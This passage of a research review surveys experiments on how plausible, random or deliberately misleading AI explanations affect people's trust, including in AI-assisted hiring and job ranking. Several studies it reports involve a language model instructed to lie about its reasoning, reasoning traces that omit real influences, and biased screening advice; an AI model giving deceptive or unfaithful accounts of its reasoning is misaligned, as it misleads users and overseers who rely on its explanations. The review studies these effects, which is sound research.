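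Comparing answers can help people notice a misleading explanation. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people judged a language model's answers in an imagined newsroom where a reporter needed a headline. The researchers told the model to lie about its reasoning in some of the explanations. People trusted the answers with those explanations less when they ranked several side by side, but not when they rated answers one at a time. Nobody checked the explanations against the model's computation, so the ones meant to be lies may not have been false, and the others may not have been faithful. Still, the single ratings are closer to how people read a message like Indeed's, which arrives alone.

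People can miss a fault in an explanation even when it is visible. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants guessed the ages of people in photographs with the help of a model's prediction and an image showing which parts of the photograph supposedly mattered to it. Some of these visual explanations were random, and some clearly did not focus on the face. Most participants still called them reasonable, rating the random ones 4.71 out of 7 and the good ones 5.37.

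The researchers measured trust by how close a participant's guess was to the model's. The random pictures did not significantly reduce trust either, even when the model's prediction was inaccurate. But the result does not rule out a moderate effect, because the random pictures could have moved people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's.

Readers do better when the fault is in an explanation's logic. Danry and colleagues distinguished explanations that would establish the verdict if true from those that would not. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was of the second type, but the type of explanation made no significant difference for true headlines.

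A user can apply a simple version of this check to a ranked list. If the first job says "Recommended because you know Excel" and the second job also requires Excel, the reason can't explain why the first job ranks higher, even if it is true. The recruiter in the earlier example could have used this check to see that a degree did not put the first candidate ahead of two others with degrees. The check works only if the user can see the competing items, and it won't catch a false reason that applies only to the first item.

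### Whether expertise protects people

The explanation misled the law students partly because they knew what a fair bail decision should depend on. They looked for race and gender in the explanation, didn't find them, and approved the model. Expertise in a subject helps people notice an objectionable reason, but it doesn't help them notice that someone has removed one.

Danry and colleagues tested whether personal traits protect people from false explanations of headlines. Scores on a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, made no significant difference. Neither did trust in AI once people saw explanations. People who claimed to know more about a topic benefited from correct verdicts given without explanations. But when they saw deceptive explanations, they believed false headlines slightly more, by 0.18 points for each standard deviation of claimed knowledge.

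Participants' claims to know a topic don't show that they knew it, and Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may explain the result. A short quiz on each topic would have measured knowledge better. The lack of a significant benefit from cognitive reflection also doesn't prove that it gives no protection. Still, nothing in these experiments supports relying on experienced users to spot bad explanations.

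### Convincing text

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports the most relevant experiment on explanations generated by a language model. The researchers compared reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers, with justifications they generated independently of that process. They asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

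People rated the reasoning traces the least helpful; the traces were called helpful in 56.5% of responses. The independent justifications did best, although they had the weakest connection with how the AI had reached its answer. Reasoning traces can also omit important influences, as the chain-of-thought experiments on hiring showed, so this wasn't a comparison between a true account and a false one. But it shows that readers can feel they understand a model better when the text they read is less closely connected to it.

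The experiment also measured false trust, which here means believing that a wrong answer is correct. The more an explanation convinced people that the answer was right, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers.

The paper warns against concluding that the unhelpful explanations were better because people who read them had less false trust. Most of the answers that came with them were wrong, so distrust was usually correct, whatever its cause. If 70 of 100 answers are wrong, for example, someone who rejects every answer will be right 70% of the time without understanding any of them. If she did the same with a system that was usually right, she would be wrong most of the time.

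In *When AI Persuades* (2026), as in Danry and colleagues' experiment, the explanations misled people about the right answer. People gave persuasive explanations of wrong answers nearly the same trust scores as ordinary explanations, and most based their trust on the explanation rather than on facts or the AI system's reputation.

Explanations may not need polished prose to raise trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested three formats with a system for Bayesian optimization, a method that chooses which settings to try next when each trial takes a lot of time or money. Trust rose with all three, but rules improved scores on five of the six parts of a trust questionnaire, pictures on three, and written language on only one. These explanations were not deliberately misleading. Participants were also more familiar with the system than in a baseline phase,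 so practice may account for some of the increase.

An explanation that looks odd can make people trust a system less than they should. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used an image classifier whose explanations made either more or less sense to humans. They significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy when the explanations made less sense. A faithful explanation of a ranker that relies on unfamiliar patterns could lower trust in the same way, which would give a company that tests its explanations on users a reason to replace it with a more familiar one.

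*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) accepts that plausible explanations can improve people's understanding of a single decision, but argues that making plausibility the goal leads to more misleading explanations and eventually damages trust in the whole system.

### When explanations fail to persuade

Several experiments found that false or random explanations either did not increase trust or reduced it. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people labelled items and could change their labels after seeing the system's labels. The researchers used three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time, and compared high-fidelity explanations, low-fidelity explanations and no explanation.

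Explanations never increased the trust that people reported. They lowered it for the best classifier and made no difference for the worst. People's behaviour showed that they relied on the middle classifier most when its explanations had high fidelity, and mistrusted it most when the explanations had low fidelity.

That last result suggests that people can detect unfaithful explanations, but the low-fidelity explanations were also nonsensical, so participants may have reacted to that and not to the mismatch with the classifier. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading rules made sense, as do the reasons that language models write.

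Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, removed this problem by using explanations that were plausible but had low faithfulness. Participants received advice from an AI and decided whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI in the group that saw the bogus explanations than in the group that saw none, and participants tended to trust their own intuition. People may already have opinions about a song contest, in which case an explanation gives them something to disagree with. Most job seekers, however, have no intuition about how a ranker compared them with other applicants.

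Honest explanations can also reduce trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied software agents that choose actions from their beliefs, goals and plans. Full explanations of a choice lowered trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. This drop was unwarranted, since the system deserved trust. Explanations that contrasted the choice with an alternative did better than full ones.

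The paper suggests that a contrast works badly when it involves an option the user had never considered. Ranked lists may avoid this problem because the next item down is a natural alternative. A contrast such as "Job A is above job B because its employer pays more" would explain an order the user can already see on the page.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments from 2023 in which explanations showed potential to reduce over-reliance, which means following an AI system when it is wrong. The benefit depended on the type of explanation, and in one of these studies, explanations were more valuable when the task was difficult.

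An explanation can help people notice a system's mistakes if checking it takes less effort than doing the task. Someone can follow a route drawn through a maze in a few seconds, although finding the route herself might take minutes. If the route crosses a wall, she knows that the system is wrong. She can check the route because she can see the maze. A job seeker who reads "We ranked this job first because of your skills" can't check that explanation the same way, because she can't see how the ranker produced the ranking.

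### Biased advice without any explanation

Wilson and colleagues' experiment is the largest on people who screen candidates with a biased AI system, but for the study of explanations it is mainly useful as a baseline. Participants saw a job description, five résumés and the AI's recommendations. The published description of the experiment mentions no reasons for the recommendations, so any influence the AI had came from the recommendations alone.

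The 528 participants completed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each task, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and other people had rated these four candidates' work histories as similar in quality. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was there to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers simulated the AI's advice, basing the moderate bias on tests of real language models and making the severe version always favour one group.

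Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, people chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. With biased advice, they favoured the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time, and did so about as often whether the bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. Experience with hiring or AI didn't change this. People who thought poorly of the recommendations followed them less, but were still sometimes influenced.

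The 90% figure in the published chart is how often White candidates made up more than half of a person's choices. Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other, so the figure shows which group got the extra place. If the favoured group got it 90% of the time, each favoured candidate would get an interview in 95% of tasks and each of the others in 55%. The ratio of those rates is 0.58, well below the 0.8 in the American guideline on discrimination.

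Participants also had little reason to go against the AI. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the AI never meant rejecting someone clearly better, and a single task gave little sign of a pattern in its recommendations. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson said that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless the biases were obvious.

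One intervention that helped was having some participants first take an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, here between race and status. Taking the test increased the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for a job by 13%.

Lakkaraju and Bastani's results suggest that giving reasons could have made the problem worse, if each recommendation came with an account of relevant experience and no mention of race. But reasons might also have reduced it, because a recruiter who read that a White candidate was recommended for management experience could find the same experience in the next résumé. Someone could settle this by repeating Wilson and colleagues' experiment with three equal groups of participants, one shown no reasons, one shown plausible reasons and one told that the AI had favoured a racial group.

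### Testing people on a ranked list

In RankSHAP's user study, people had to reconstruct a ranker's order. The study did not test plausible reasons that were true of the item but were not why the ranker placed it where it did. The matching-skills message, Indeed's invitations and a language model's verdict on a résumé can all give reasons of this kind.

An experiment on misleading explanations could use a ranker with known weights, such as those estimated for Malt's freelancers. Under those weights, being new to the platform lowers a freelancer's score four times as much as having skills that don't quite match. For a freelancer with both disadvantages, one group would read that her short history on the platform lowered her rank, a second would read that her skills did, and a third would get no explanation. All three groups would then choose whether a small first project or a programming course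 would raise her rank more. Both statements about her are true, so participants would have to learn something about the ranker to answer correctly.

The researchers could vary the conditions separately by showing the other freelancers' profiles to half of the participants, recruiting some people who hire developers for a living, and writing each reason in both plain and polished language. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct answers from 70% to 50%, they would need about 93 people in each group, roughly nine times as many as Lakkaraju and Bastani or Eiband and colleagues had.
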